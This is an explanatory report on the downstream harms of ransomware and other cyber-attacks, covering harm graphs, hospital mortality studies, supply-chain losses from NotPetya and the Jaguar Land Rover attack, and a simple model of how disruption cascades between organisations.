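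The graphs contain little reputational harm. This fits the interviews, in which operators had often worried about their image more than they needed to. But Pattnaik and colleagues caution that their published sources may have missed such harm.

Some harms never appear in the sources. After WannaCry, a hospital could not have formally reported a death as the result of a cyberattack, because its forms had no code for one. Official figures therefore couldn't have shown such a death, though this isn't evidence that one occurred. Ransomware makes the problem worse by disabling the systems that would normally record the harm, such as Ireland's waiting lists and Hackney's safeguarding files.

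### How far to trust an arrow

The arrows carry no weight, probability or time. In Hackney, 184 households waited three extra working days for their housing benefit and Miss B waited ten months for a revised claim, yet the same label could cover both cases. The graph would show that late benefits had harmed residents, but not how many households were affected. Pattnaik and colleagues acknowledge that time is missing, and observe that harm to systems usually comes early, while psychological harm may come at once or much later.

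The arrows also show the causes and effects reported in the sources. The researchers deliberately didn't reorder or question the sequences they found, though they compared sources where they could. This keeps their own theories out of the graph, but any mistakes in the sources can end up in it.

In a second Hackney case, somebody checked whether the attack had caused the harm a resident feared. A woman with a partner and three children in a two-bedroom home had told the council about her newborn twins in July 2020. The council was slow to act, and after the attack it couldn't update her place on the housing register. She feared she had missed out on a suitable home because of the delay. A coder who read only her complaint could reasonably have drawn an arrow from the locked register to the missed home.

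In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's decision *London Borough of Hackney (21 011 226)* (2022), the investigator looked at 28 four-bedroom homes that the council had let in about two years. All had gone to households with earlier dates on the register than the complainant's. The delay had caused her distress and uncertainty, but she had not missed out on a home because of it. In a later case, *London Borough of Hackney (22 005 329)* (2023), another applicant was left not knowing whether she would otherwise have got a home. The graph has only one kind of arrow, but these cases need separate kinds for causal links that are established, refuted and unknown.

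Victims and operators both have reasons to blame an attack, so a claim alone isn't enough to justify drawing an arrow from the attack to a harm. In Ireland, a fire officer claimed that he had lost €1,400 in cryptocurrency because of the attack on the HSE. He lost his appeal in July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Fire officer who lost €1,400 in cryptocurrency through work phone loses appeal* (2026). The failure of his claim doesn't prove that the attack played no part in his loss.

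When a tenant complained, Hackney Council said that records lost in the attack had hindered its response. The Housing Ombudsman found that the council hadn't made all reasonable efforts to search emails or interview staff, as Local Government Lawyer reported. The records really were missing, but their loss only partly explained the problems with the council's response.

Researchers can also introduce errors when they summarise their sources. Pattnaik and colleagues write that the Irish attack led to the closure of the HSE's 4,000 locations, but 4,000 is PwC's figure for the number of places where the HSE operates, and many of them stayed open. The error is in the text rather than the graph, but it would badly mislead a reader about the scale of the attack.

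Grouping events can also create a path that no patient experienced, even when each arrow is correct. Suppose one Irish patient missed radiotherapy and stayed calm, while another waited hours for a blood test and was furious. If both events are grouped under "Disrupted clinical services", the graph will contain a path from the missing treatment plans to an angry patient, although the angry patient was only waiting for a blood test. Checking the original passages before relying on a long path solves this problem.

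The graph also has points only for harms. It leaves out decisions, such as the HSE's choice to switch everything off or Hackney's choice to keep building its own software, and outside causes, such as Covid-19. These are often what someone would want to know about to prevent the next harm. Adding them as a different kind of point would be simple, but it would make the drawing more crowded.

A bigger graph doesn't necessarily mean a more harmful attack, because an operator that publishes nothing will tend to get a small, simple graph. The Irish graph was one of the richest of the eight, which Pattnaik and colleagues attribute to the official review. Only the NHS attack had a similar public report.

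### Counting harms across many incidents

Axon and colleagues (2019), whose work Pattnaik and colleagues describe, used cyber-insurance claims to put numbers on the arrows. Their "harm-propagation trees" show how often each harm occurred and how strongly one harm was linked to another.

As an invented example, suppose 200 claims mention locked data, and 80 of those also mention lost income. The chance of lost income given locked data is then 80/200, or 40%. An organisation could use such a figure to decide which harm to prepare for first, which it couldn't do from an unweighted graph.

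The figure would still not prove that the locked data caused the lost income, because some other part of the attack might have caused both. Insurance claims also tend to record harms that have a price. A council might claim for the consultants who restored its care records, but would be unlikely to claim for the resident who couldn't wash. Pattnaik and colleagues therefore expected their own method to capture a wider range of harms, and they were surely right.

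One could combine the two approaches by drawing many harm graphs and counting how often each arrow appears. Pattnaik and colleagues hope to put their graphs into a form that software can compare, but eight incidents are far too few for useful percentages. If an arrow appeared in four of the eight graphs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 16% and 84%. Even that range assumes the incidents were a random sample of attacks, but they were famous ones.

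*The Cyber Harm Framework*, from Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, is meant to help governments decide where spending on security would prevent the most harm. Its case studies are designed to record what each harm cost, how long it lasted and whether it was a direct or indirect effect of the incident. They are also designed to identify the dependencies that let harm spread from one organisation to another.

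Such a record would include a duration and a sum of money for Miss B's underpaid benefit. It couldn't include them for people whose losses nobody investigated, and the Oxford researchers, like Pattnaik and colleagues, rely on well-reported incidents. Miss B's losses are on record because she complained to the council twice and then went to the ombudsman.

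## How an attack reaches patients, including those of other hospitals

A harm graph can include only what somebody noticed and wrote down. Researchers can check for harm more systematically in hospitals, because health insurers keep a record of every stay they pay for, including whether the patient left alive. Researchers can use these records to look for unreported harm, both at the attacked hospital and at nearby hospitals, where many of the patients it turns away go.

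### What goes wrong on the wards

In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 published case studies of cyber-attacks on health services in 13 countries and found 132 harms to patients. They added 184 Reddit posts in which patients and staff described attacks, for a total of 316.

Many of the harms came from missing information. Some clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Surgeons who couldn't open a patient's scans risked operating at the wrong level of the spine. If nobody recorded an allergy when the patient arrived, ward staff were unlikely to discover it later.

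Other patients had to wait. One post reported a four-hour delay in a blood test used to diagnose heart attacks. In another, a clinician said it had taken six hours to get a dying patient comfort care and morphine. Some hospitals also lost their phones, pagers or electronic doors, and staff described patients dying while colleagues couldn't reach the people they needed.

Some harm is much harder to spot. McCarthy and colleagues found that 2.1% of patients with broken hips developed pressure ulcers in hospital before an attack and 3.1% did afterwards. Patients also get pressure ulcers when there is no attack, so nobody could know from one patient's ulcer that the attack caused it. The increase is visible only in the totals, and it could be partly due to chance.

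The review is a good guide to what can go wrong, but not to how often. Straw and colleagues left out studies that didn't cover effects on patients, so the review includes few attacks that did no harm. They also counted every study equally, whatever its quality. A clinician checked that the Reddit posts were relevant but had no way to verify them.

### Deaths among patients already in hospital

The best estimate of how often attacks kill patients comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026). In an earlier draft, they explained that it wasn't obvious in advance that attacks would harm patients. American hospitals often give patients more treatment than is useful, so a week with fewer scans and tests might do little damage.

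The researchers first built a database of ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021. They combined data from a security firm with the breach reports that providers must file by law, and used news coverage to record the disruption. They found 374 attacks, 74 of which hit a total of 163 hospitals. They then linked the attacks to claims on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over.

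To study how attacks affect deaths, Neprash and colleagues concentrated on patients who were already in the hospital when it discovered the attack, because the hospital couldn't have selected them in response to an attack it didn't know about. Patients admitted later may be healthier or sicker than usual, since an attacked hospital sends ambulances elsewhere, so simply comparing deaths before and during an attack would be misleading.

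Another problem is that sick people stay longer, so the patients in bed on any given day tend to be sicker than those who arrived in the previous few weeks and have already gone. To allow for this, the researchers made the same comparison at similar hospitals that weren't attacked. There, patients still in bed on the day were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die in hospital than patients whose stay had already ended. At the attacked hospitals, this gap was 1.2 points wider.

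Economists call this method difference-in-differences and treat the extra gap as the effect of the attack. That estimate would be wrong if the attacked hospitals happened to have unusually ill patients on those days. But when Neprash and colleagues adjusted for age, existing illnesses, intensive care and other characteristics, the extra gap barely changed, at 1.27 points.

The comparison hospitals were in the same state but in a different hospital region (an area whose patients tend to use the same major hospitals). Hospitals in the same region may have been taking the attacked hospital's patients, which would have made them a poor comparison. The researchers also repeated the analysis using hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later, which are presumably more similar as targets, and the estimate was 1.40 points.

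On average, about 3.7% of the patients in the analysis died in hospital, so the two estimates amount to a relative rise of 34% to 38%. These figures come from the published abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) reproduces. According to the abstract, the number of patients treated also fell by 17% to 24% in the first week. Patient numbers recovered within three weeks.

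The percentage rise in deaths is easy to misread because it compares the extra deaths with the average for all patients in the analysis. Patients still in the hospital when an attack began were sicker than average and more likely to die even without one. In the main comparison, their deaths rose by between about 20% and 34% relative to their own normal risk. The absolute increase, roughly one more death for every 80 Medicare patients in the hospital when an attack began, is safer to quote.

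Even that figure is uncertain, because the margin of error on the main estimate runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. But one or two disasters don't account for the result. When the researchers left out two large attacks that had each hit several hospitals at once, the estimates fell only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, though they were also less certain because they were based on fewer patients.

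In the draft, McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths when they counted up to 30 days after patients left hospital. Some of the extra hospital deaths may therefore have been people who would otherwise have died soon afterwards at home or in a hospice. The longer count also includes many deaths unrelated to the attack, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The attacks probably killed some patients who would have recovered, but the data can't show what share of the extra deaths they were.

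### Why the estimated number of deaths rose

A widely repeated estimate is that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Paubox's *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase* notes that this figure comes from an earlier working version of the study. Straw and colleagues give the newer estimate as 69 to 76 deaths, or about one a month.

The draft had estimated that the death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points with one comparison group and 1.2 with the other. The lower estimate was only marginally significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced it. In October 2023, Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that deaths rose by about 20% to 35%, but that the results could change during peer review.

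The estimates changed between the draft and the published version, and one likely reason is a better comparison group. The draft used all 1,926 general hospitals in the same state but outside the region. Neprash and colleagues later narrowed this group to 873 hospitals that they had matched to the attacked ones. The estimate from this comparison rose from 0.77 to 1.27 points, while the one based on hospitals attacked later rose much less.

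Dividing the estimated deaths by the estimated rise in risk gives about 5,500 patients at risk in the draft and about 5,400 in the published version. The researchers therefore raised their estimate of the danger to each patient, not the number of patients.

The new range is narrower because the two comparisons now agree more closely, but it doesn't include the margin of error, which widens the plausible number of deaths to between about 20 and about 120. The count leaves out younger patients, older people with private Medicare plans, and anyone who arrived after the attack began, so the true total is probably higher, though nobody has measured it.

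ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly* quotes another figure, a rise in deaths of up to 55%. This also comes from the draft, and it was the higher of two estimates for only the 31 most severe attacks, in which hospitals diverted ambulances or delayed planned care. It's reasonable to expect more deaths in those attacks, but the figure shouldn't be quoted as the effect of ransomware in general.

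### Where the other patients go

When an attacked hospital treats a fifth fewer patients, most of the people it doesn't treat are still ill. Researchers in San Diego could see where some of them went after ransomware hit a provider there on 1 May 2021. The provider, whose four hospitals handled about a quarter of the county's inpatients, lost its electronic records and imaging systems, and the disruption lasted four weeks.

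In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments with working computers, run by a neighbouring provider, not the one attacked. They don't name the attacked provider, but Michigan Public (2023) identifies it as Scripps from the date and place. Hospitals are very reluctant to discuss attacks they have suffered, Michigan Public reports, but Dameff worked at the neighbouring provider, so he and his colleagues could use its records.

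They compared the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks of disruption.

| At the two neighbouring emergency departments | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Typical wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 |
| Stroke alerts | 59 | 103 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

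The typical patient who needed a bed on a ward also spent about 14 hours in the emergency department, up from about 10. Ransomware doesn't cause strokes, so most of the additional stroke patients presumably came from the area normally served by the attacked hospitals, one of which was a specialist stroke centre.

The departments still coped well with the most urgent cases. The typical stroke patient had a brain scan within 18 minutes of arrival, compared with 19 before the attack. Clot-dissolving treatment started about as quickly as before, though too few patients received it for a proper comparison. Staff seem to have kept treating stroke patients promptly while people with less urgent problems waited longer or gave up waiting.

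Dameff and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the increase could have had other causes, such as the season or an outbreak of illness. But ambulance arrivals and stroke numbers rose when the attack began and fell back when it ended, so the attack is by far the most likely explanation for most of the increase.

Other attacks have had similar but smaller effects. Rahi Abouk and David Powell studied eight attacks that disrupted 15 Californian hospitals between 2014 and 2020. Emergency visits to those hospitals fell by 16% in the second week, while visits to nearby hospitals rose by as much as 7%, according to *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*. The attacked hospitals took up to eight weeks to return to normal.

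Rural patients have fewer alternatives when their hospital is attacked. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) reports that the journey from an attacked hospital to the nearest unattacked one is four to seven times as long in rural areas as in urban ones. Emergency visits fell by only 10% at the rural hospitals, compared with 19% at the urban ones, perhaps because rural patients had nowhere else to go. Neprash is now leading a study of the long-term effects on rural hospitals and on those that treat many poor patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

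### How neighbours can be crowded without a measurable rise in deaths

The national data also show patients moving to other hospitals. In the draft, McGlave and colleagues found that total emergency visits across whole hospital regions hardly changed during an attack. Since the attacked hospitals were seeing far fewer people, nearby hospitals must have taken nearly all the displaced emergency patients. They also took most of the displaced inpatients.

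Ransomware attacks affect a large part of the country. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* counts 163 attacked hospitals, only about 4% of the total, but they were in 72 of the 306 hospital regions.

Yet neither the draft nor the published version found a rise in deaths among patients at the neighbouring hospitals. Dameff and colleagues didn't find one in San Diego either. They measured crowding, and the one group of very urgent patients they followed closely got treatment on time.

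San Diego was also an extreme case. The attack disrupted a quarter of the county's inpatient care for a month, while many attacks cause little or no disruption. Suppose a hospital treats 10% of a region's patients and turns away a fifth of them. If all of those patients spread evenly across the region's other hospitals, those hospitals have only about 2% more patients, which they can probably absorb.

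Deaths on the wards don't include everything that happens to displaced patients. Someone who gives up waiting in a crowded emergency department and dies at home never becomes an inpatient. The analysis of neighbouring hospitals in the published appendix covers patients who were already in their beds when the attack began, so it leaves out displaced patients, who arrived later. In the draft, McGlave and colleagues also checked patients who arrived during the first week and found no rise in deaths among them, but many of these patients would have gone to the neighbouring hospital anyway.

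The estimates are also imprecise, especially for the hospital closest to each attack, where one would expect the most crowding. Neprash and colleagues' best estimate for these hospitals is almost no change in deaths, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of nearly a quarter. The estimate for all the hospitals in the region together is more precise, and makes a rise of more than about 11% unlikely.

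These averages could easily hide a serious effect on a small group. Straw and colleagues cite a study by Pham and colleagues of people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and were taken to hospitals near an attacked one. The proportion who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. The lower figure probably rests on very few patients, since one survivor among 22 would give 4.5%. The drop still suggests that cardiac arrests are a good place to look for deaths among displaced patients, because someone in cardiac arrest can't wait for a longer ambulance journey.

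The length of an attack also matters. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that the 2017 attack reduced admissions at infected hospitals by about 6%. It detected no difference in deaths, but Dameff and colleagues point out that WannaCry lasted less than a day and that the hospitals recovered fairly quickly.

A later analysis, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, seems to contradict this by linking WannaCry to a rise of about 7 points in an index of hospital deaths for 2017. An attack this short is very unlikely to have caused a rise that large. On such indexes, 100 usually stands for the expected number of deaths, so 7 points would mean nearly four extra weeks' worth of deaths in a year. The hospitals WannaCry hit probably differed from the rest in other ways, such as having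 older equipment and less money.

### Synnovis, June 2024

Synnovis tests blood and other samples for hospitals and GPs, mainly in south-east London. Two NHS hospital trusts and a private laboratory firm own it. Ransomware hit Synnovis on 3 June 2024 and sharply reduced the number of tests it could process.

The attack delayed over 11,000 outpatient appointments and planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). Many GPs couldn't order blood tests. Synnovis didn't fully restore its services until December.

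Staff recorded nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack, and patients' care suffered in 170 of them. The harm was severe in one case, moderate in 14 and low in the rest, according to Health Service Journal figures cited in the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. The 170 cases are few compared with the 11,000 delayed appointments, but they include only harm that staff noticed and reported. If a postponed appointment led to a late diagnosis a year later, nobody may have connected it with the attack.

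The stolen data took much longer to deal with. On 20 June 2024 the criminals, a group called Qilin, published files from a drive that Synnovis used for administration. Synnovis has found no evidence that Qilin published the company's main database of test results. The published files were fragmented and incomplete, and it took more than a year to work out whose data they contained.

In November 2025, Synnovis was still telling hospitals and GP practices which of their data the criminals had taken. Each organisation then had to decide whether to contact its patients. Some of the files held names, NHS numbers or test results, though NHS England says many of the results would be hard for a layperson to understand. So a patient could have had her delayed operation and recovered before anyone could tell her whether her data had leaked.

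### Contributing causes and sole causes

One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. The hospital's trust investigated and found that several factors contributed to the death, including "a long wait for a blood test result" caused by the attack. The BBC's report doesn't list the other factors.

The attack was thus a contributing cause of the death, one of several things that helped bring it about. Hardly any second-order harm has a sole cause, one that would have been enough by itself, because the harm reaches people through circumstances that already exist. For example, a patient who urgently needs a blood test is usually already ill, and a late result does no physical harm unless it affects the treatment.

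The trust's public statement supports the claim that the attack contributed to a death, but it doesn't establish that the patient would otherwise have lived. Perhaps the patient would have survived if the result had come on time, despite the other things that went wrong. Or perhaps the patient would probably have died anyway, and the delay took away a small chance of survival.

A harm graph of the incident should also show the other factors, because removing one of them might have saved the patient even while the laboratory was down.

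None of this excuses the attackers. Qilin told the BBC that it was sorry for the harm but "not to blame". However, a gang that disables a laboratory can expect some of the patients who depend on it to be seriously ill, and the attack is so dangerous because of their illness.

The American figures have the opposite limitation from the King's investigation, since they give an estimate of how many extra patients died but don't show which ones. Among Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began, the main estimate is that between a sixth and a quarter of hospital deaths were extra. A doctor usually couldn't tell from the notes whether a particular patient's death was one of them. Official forms may not help either if, as after WannaCry, they have no code for deaths caused by a cyber-attack.

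Courts have had little chance to decide whether a ransomware attack harmed a particular patient. In the United States, a lawsuit alleged that a hospital's failures during an attack had contributed to a baby's death. The hospital denied responsibility, and the two sides settled for an undisclosed sum (SecureWorld, 2024), so the court never decided whether the baby would have lived if the hospital's computers had been working.

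## How disruption passes through suppliers and adds up across a country

A customer whose supplier stops delivering can use up its stocks, find another supplier or do without. A hospital can't stockpile blood test results, so it is affected within hours when its supplier stops providing them. A factory with two weeks of parts can carry on for two weeks before its own customers have to wait. The customer's loss therefore depends on both how much the supplier has lost and how long the customer can manage without it.

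Some people depend on an organisation without thinking of themselves as its customers. After the attack on Hackney Council, staff couldn't process land registry searches, which depressed the local housing market, according to RUSI's *Beyond the Bottom Line*. Someone selling a flat there might have had no other dealings with the council that month.

### What NotPetya cost other companies

The best measurement of how such losses spread comes from the NotPetya attack. On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, destructive software that looked like ransomware. It displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had no system for keeping track of the decryption codes, so victims could not have recovered their data by paying.

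The attackers targeted Ukraine by hiding NotPetya in accounting software that companies there used for their taxes. It reached multinationals through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. The drugmaker Merck couldn't fill orders for some vaccines. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs in ten days, while its staff handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand.

In *Pirates without borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) studied how NotPetya affected companies that traded with its victims. They searched company filings and news articles and found eight listed companies that NotPetya had hit directly. They then used a commercial database of business relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight. The detailed figures are in an earlier version of the paper (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, revised 2021).

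They compared these firms, before and after the attack, with firms of similar size in the same industry and country that had no such link. Neprash and colleagues used the same method, called difference-in-differences, to study hospital deaths. It suits this question well because manufacturers are unlikely to choose a shipping company based on whether it has an office in Ukraine. If two American makers of medical equipment use different shippers, and only one of the shippers has an office there, any gap that opens between the manufacturers after the attack is probably due to the attack.

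The customers' annual profits, measured as a share of their assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of what a typical firm in the sample earned. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the customers lost $7.3 billion in total, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight victims reported.

The multiple of four is much less certain than the existence of a loss. All five versions of the analysis gave similar estimates of the fall in profits, between 1.0 and 1.5 points. But with its margin of error, the main estimate ranges from about 0.1 to 2.5 points. If the total loss scales with it, that loss could be from under $1 billion to about $14 billion.

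Customers with five or more suppliers in the victim's industry had no measurable loss, while profits at those with four or fewer fell by 2.9 points. Losses were also larger when the victim sold something specialised.

Affected customers also coped by spending their cash reserves and borrowing more, mainly through existing bank credit lines. Banks charged these customers higher interest because they looked riskier, but the customers repaid as reliably as other firms. They didn't cut jobs or investment. Within six months they had taken on 13% to 15% more new suppliers in the victim's industry than similar firms had, and they later became more likely to drop the victim.

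The losses seem to have stopped at the victims' direct customers. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on those customers' own customers, or on the victims' suppliers. The economy was growing at the time and credit was easy to get, so the same attack in a recession might have spread further.

These results may not hold for public services, because the researchers left out hospitals and government agencies, which the databases don't cover, and most of the firms they studied were large. Buffers that a large firm can have, such as several shipping companies and a credit line, protected NotPetya's indirect victims, but a tenant has only one council and may have no savings or credit.

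### Jaguar Land Rover

A company can pass on harm in ways other than failing to deliver. Gofman (2020), discussing *Pirates without Borders*, lists three channels. An attacked company may buy and sell less, which affects both its suppliers and its customers. It may run short of money and take longer to pay. The attack may also reach its trading partners through their computer systems.

The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) spread harm through the first two channels. The company shut down its IT in response, and its main British plants made no cars for about five weeks. Suppliers lost orders, and they also had to wait for money they had already earned because the shutdown had disrupted JLR's invoicing. JLR said in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (25 September 2025) that it was working to clear a backlog of payments to suppliers.

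The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents on a five-point scale, reported that some suppliers had cut pay or laid off staff. At least one took out a loan with a personal guarantee to stay in business. Suppliers had no measurable loss from NotPetya, however. The most likely explanation is that those suppliers were mostly large companies with many other buyers, while a small firm that makes one part for one Land Rover model can't sell it to anyone else.

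The attack on Jaguar Land Rover may not have been ransomware in the usual sense. *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that experts suspect sabotage by the Russian state, partly because the attackers used new ransomware but apparently never demanded a ransom. The attackers' motive made no difference to suppliers waiting to be paid.

The centre estimated that the attack cost British organisations £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. It said the attack appeared to be the most economically damaging cyber event to hit the UK. According to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*, more than half of the cost fell on JLR and most of the rest on its suppliers.

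The estimate comes from a model based on public accounts, industry benchmarks and conversations with people in the trade, using information available by 17 October. The centre estimated that each week without production cost JLR £108 million in lost profit and bills it still had to pay. Five weeks at that rate comes to £540 million. The centre assumed that production would recover in a straight line from 8 October to early January. Output would therefore average half its usual level for nearly 13 weeks, which adds roughly £690 million.

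By this arithmetic, JLR lost more during the assumed recovery than during the shutdown. If full production had returned in mid-November instead, JLR's loss would be nearly £400 million smaller, enough on its own to take the total below the bottom of the centre's range. The centre says its figure is sensitive to the recovery date. It used the same production assumptions to estimate the losses of nearly a thousand direct suppliers and the thousands of firms that supply them, so an error about JLR's recovery would affect the whole total.

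The centre also assumed that JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent. The Record reported that JLR set up a scheme to pay some of them in advance and that the government provided emergency support. The government also guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the centre's technical committee, later called the guarantee "an unfortunate precedent" because the government had no clear criteria for it, according to SC Media UK's *UK watchdog raises concerns over Jaguar Land Rover's cyber bailout*. His concern is fair where future requests from other companies are involved. But if the support did prevent bankruptcies, it did so by giving firms time, much as the credit lines did after NotPetya.

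### A licensing office in Alabama

An organisation can be essential to others without selling them anything. On 1 September 2026 a cyber incident took the Alabama Board of Nursing's licensing system offline as more than 80,000 registered nurses were preparing to renew their licences. DysruptionHub's *Alabama Board of Nursing cyber incident disrupts licensing statewide* (2026) found nothing to establish that the incident was ransomware, and the board hadn't said whether anyone had taken data.

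The board switched to paper applications. By 16 September its staff had processed all those they had received, and they arranged to collect more at six community colleges. Employers could check licences in a national database, but its Alabama records stopped at 31 August. Some new applicants couldn't get a licence number straight away. The interim head of the state nurses' association said hospitals and clinics across Alabama were having to delay hiring.

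When the licensing system is disrupted, a nurse can't get her licence number, so she can't start work. She loses wages, and the hospital loses her shifts. DysruptionHub doesn't report that short staffing harmed any patients, and a delay of two or three weeks may not have.

The incident also weakened the monitoring of some nurses on probation or in an alternative-to-discipline program, because the online tools they use to report to the board were down. Random drug tests continued, but the board waived the self-reports due on 5 September.

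### Cascades and common causes

When several organisations fail at around the same time, the failure may have spread from one to the next, or they may all have failed for the same reason. Engineers who study power, water and telephone networks have long distinguished between the two. In *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001), Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly define a cascading failure as a disruption in one system that makes part of a second system fail. In a common-cause failure, two or more systems fail at once from a shared cause, such as a flood that reaches both a power station and a telephone exchange.

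The JLR attack caused a cascade, in which disruption spread from one firm to others. The Cyber Monitoring Centre contrasts it with the faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike, a common-cause failure that disrupted thousands of firms at once. The 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer program, was also a common-cause failure. A single flaw in the program let one gang steal data from more than 2,600 organisations, according to figures that MacColl and colleagues cite. One victim handled personnel records for other organisations, so the theft also affected staff at British Airways, Boots and the BBC.

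A single incident can involve both a common cause and a cascade. NotPetya reached its eight large victims through the same Ukrainian accounting software, and the losses then cascaded from each victim to its customers.

The difference between a cascade and a common-cause failure matters most when choosing a precaution. A second supplier protects very well against a cascade, as the customers with five or more suppliers found, but it may be useless against a common cause. A hospital with a backup laboratory gains nothing if both laboratories run the same software and that software fails. AI systems built on the same model can share faults in the same way. Recovery also differs, because repairing the first victim of a cascade lets the others restart, while after a common-cause failure each victim needs its own repair.

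Rinaldi and colleagues also describe an escalating failure, in which one disruption makes a separate one worse or slower to fix. Hackney's housing repairs fit this because the attack took away records that the council needed to clear a backlog that predated the attack.

### A model of lost output

The engineers Yacov Haimes and Joost Santos developed a simple way to calculate how far a loss spreads. They adapted it from the tables that economists use to show how much each industry buys from the others. The equation is

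q = Aq + c

Here q lists the share of normal output that each organisation loses in the end, which Haimes and Santos call its inoperability. The list c gives the share that each loses at the start, before any effects spread. The table A records how much each organisation depends on each of the others. If a hospital depends on a laboratory at 0.5, the hospital loses 5% of its output for every 10% that the laboratory loses.

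Take an invented case in which an attack costs a laboratory 60% of its output. A hospital depends on the laboratory at 0.5. The laboratory depends on the hospital at 0.1, perhaps because the hospital's porters bring the samples. A clinic depends on the hospital at 0.4. This gives three equations:

- laboratory = 0.6 + 0.1 × hospital
- hospital = 0.5 × laboratory
- clinic = 0.4 × hospital

One can calculate the losses in rounds. The laboratory's 60% loss causes a 30% loss at the hospital. The hospital's loss then causes a 12% loss at the clinic and a further 3% loss at the laboratory, bringing the laboratory's total to 63%. That extra 3% adds another 1.5% to the hospital's loss, and so on, with each round much smaller than the one before. The totals settle at about 63% for the laboratory, 32% for the hospital and 13% for the clinic.

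The equations can also be used to estimate how much a precaution would reduce losses. If the hospital could send half of the affected samples elsewhere, its dependence on the laboratory would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The hospital's loss would then fall to about 15% and the clinic's to about 6%, even though the clinic had taken no precautions itself.

A common-cause failure goes into the list c instead. Suppose the same faulty software had also directly reduced the clinic's output by 30%. With the original dependences, the clinic would lose about 43% of its output, and a backup laboratory would prevent only a small part of that loss.

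The model fits one feature of the NotPetya results, since its losses shrink at each step and could easily become too small to detect among the customers' customers. But the basic version ignores time, so it gives the same result for a day's outage as for a month's, although Haimes and colleagues later added gradual recovery. It also assumes that losses are proportional, whereas a hospital might cope well without a tenth of its blood tests but have to close its operating theatres if it lost nine-tenths of them.

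The numbers in A are another weakness, because Haimes and Santos took them from national accounts, which record what industries pay one another. Hospitals pay a nursing board little or nothing, so the numbers would barely reflect its importance, yet a hospital can't put an unlicensed nurse on a ward. To measure dependence in public services, somebody would have to ask the staff what they can't do without.

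Lost output is also a poor measure of harm to people. A hospital that loses 32% of its output by postponing cataract operations harms patients less than one that loses the same share by turning away people with strokes. In this model, a laboratory that sends out wrong results on time has no lost output.

### Public trust

Third-order harms, the cumulative effects on society, include more than lost output. Of the other harms, the one most often feared is that people stop trusting the state to protect them. RUSI cites a study of a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf, after which local people's trust in the government and security agencies fell sharply.

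This is evidence that an attack can damage trust, but it comes from one city after one attack on a hospital, an especially alarming target. An attack on a council's parking office may not have the same effect, and each new attack may not lower trust by the same amount, since people might instead get used to them.

Britain has much less evidence. MacColl and colleagues include reduced faith in public services among the effects of ransomware, but they interviewed victims' staff and specialists, who can't say what the public thinks. Finding out would take repeated surveys of people who live near an attacked organisation and of similar people who don't.

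A fall in trust would also be hard to attribute to ransomware. Hackney's tenants, for instance, had many other reasons to be frustrated with the council.

### What it costs a country

The most widely available national figures count ransom payments, which are a poor measure of harm. American financial institutions linked $1.2 billion of payments to ransomware in 2021, and RUSI thinks this was probably a small fraction of the true amount because many victims report nothing. Even a complete count of payments would miss most of the damage. For example, it would leave out the attack on JLR, since apparently nobody asked for a ransom.

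Estimates of wider losses are scarce. Leiserson (2025) writes in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* that independent assessments of what incidents cost hardly exist. Victims and the firms that help them have the best data but little reason to pool or publish it. Those that do publish figures differ over which costs to attribute to the attack.

A former FBI official, whom Muncaster quotes, put the cost of the attack on JLR, for example, at about $350 million (roughly £270 million) in the company's 2026 financial year. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate implies at least £950 million. The lower figure may cover only what JLR spent on dealing with the attack, and not the profit it lost on cars it never built. Both figures could then be right, but adding one company's narrow figure to another's broad one would give a meaningless total.

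The centre at least uses a consistent method across incidents. It estimated that the 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op cost £270 million to £440 million, which brings the total with JLR to about £1.9 billion to £2.5 billion. Leiserson is impressed by the centre's work but notes that it still has to check its first estimates against later data. The total also leaves out the many smaller attacks on firms, schools and councils, whose combined cost nobody has added up.

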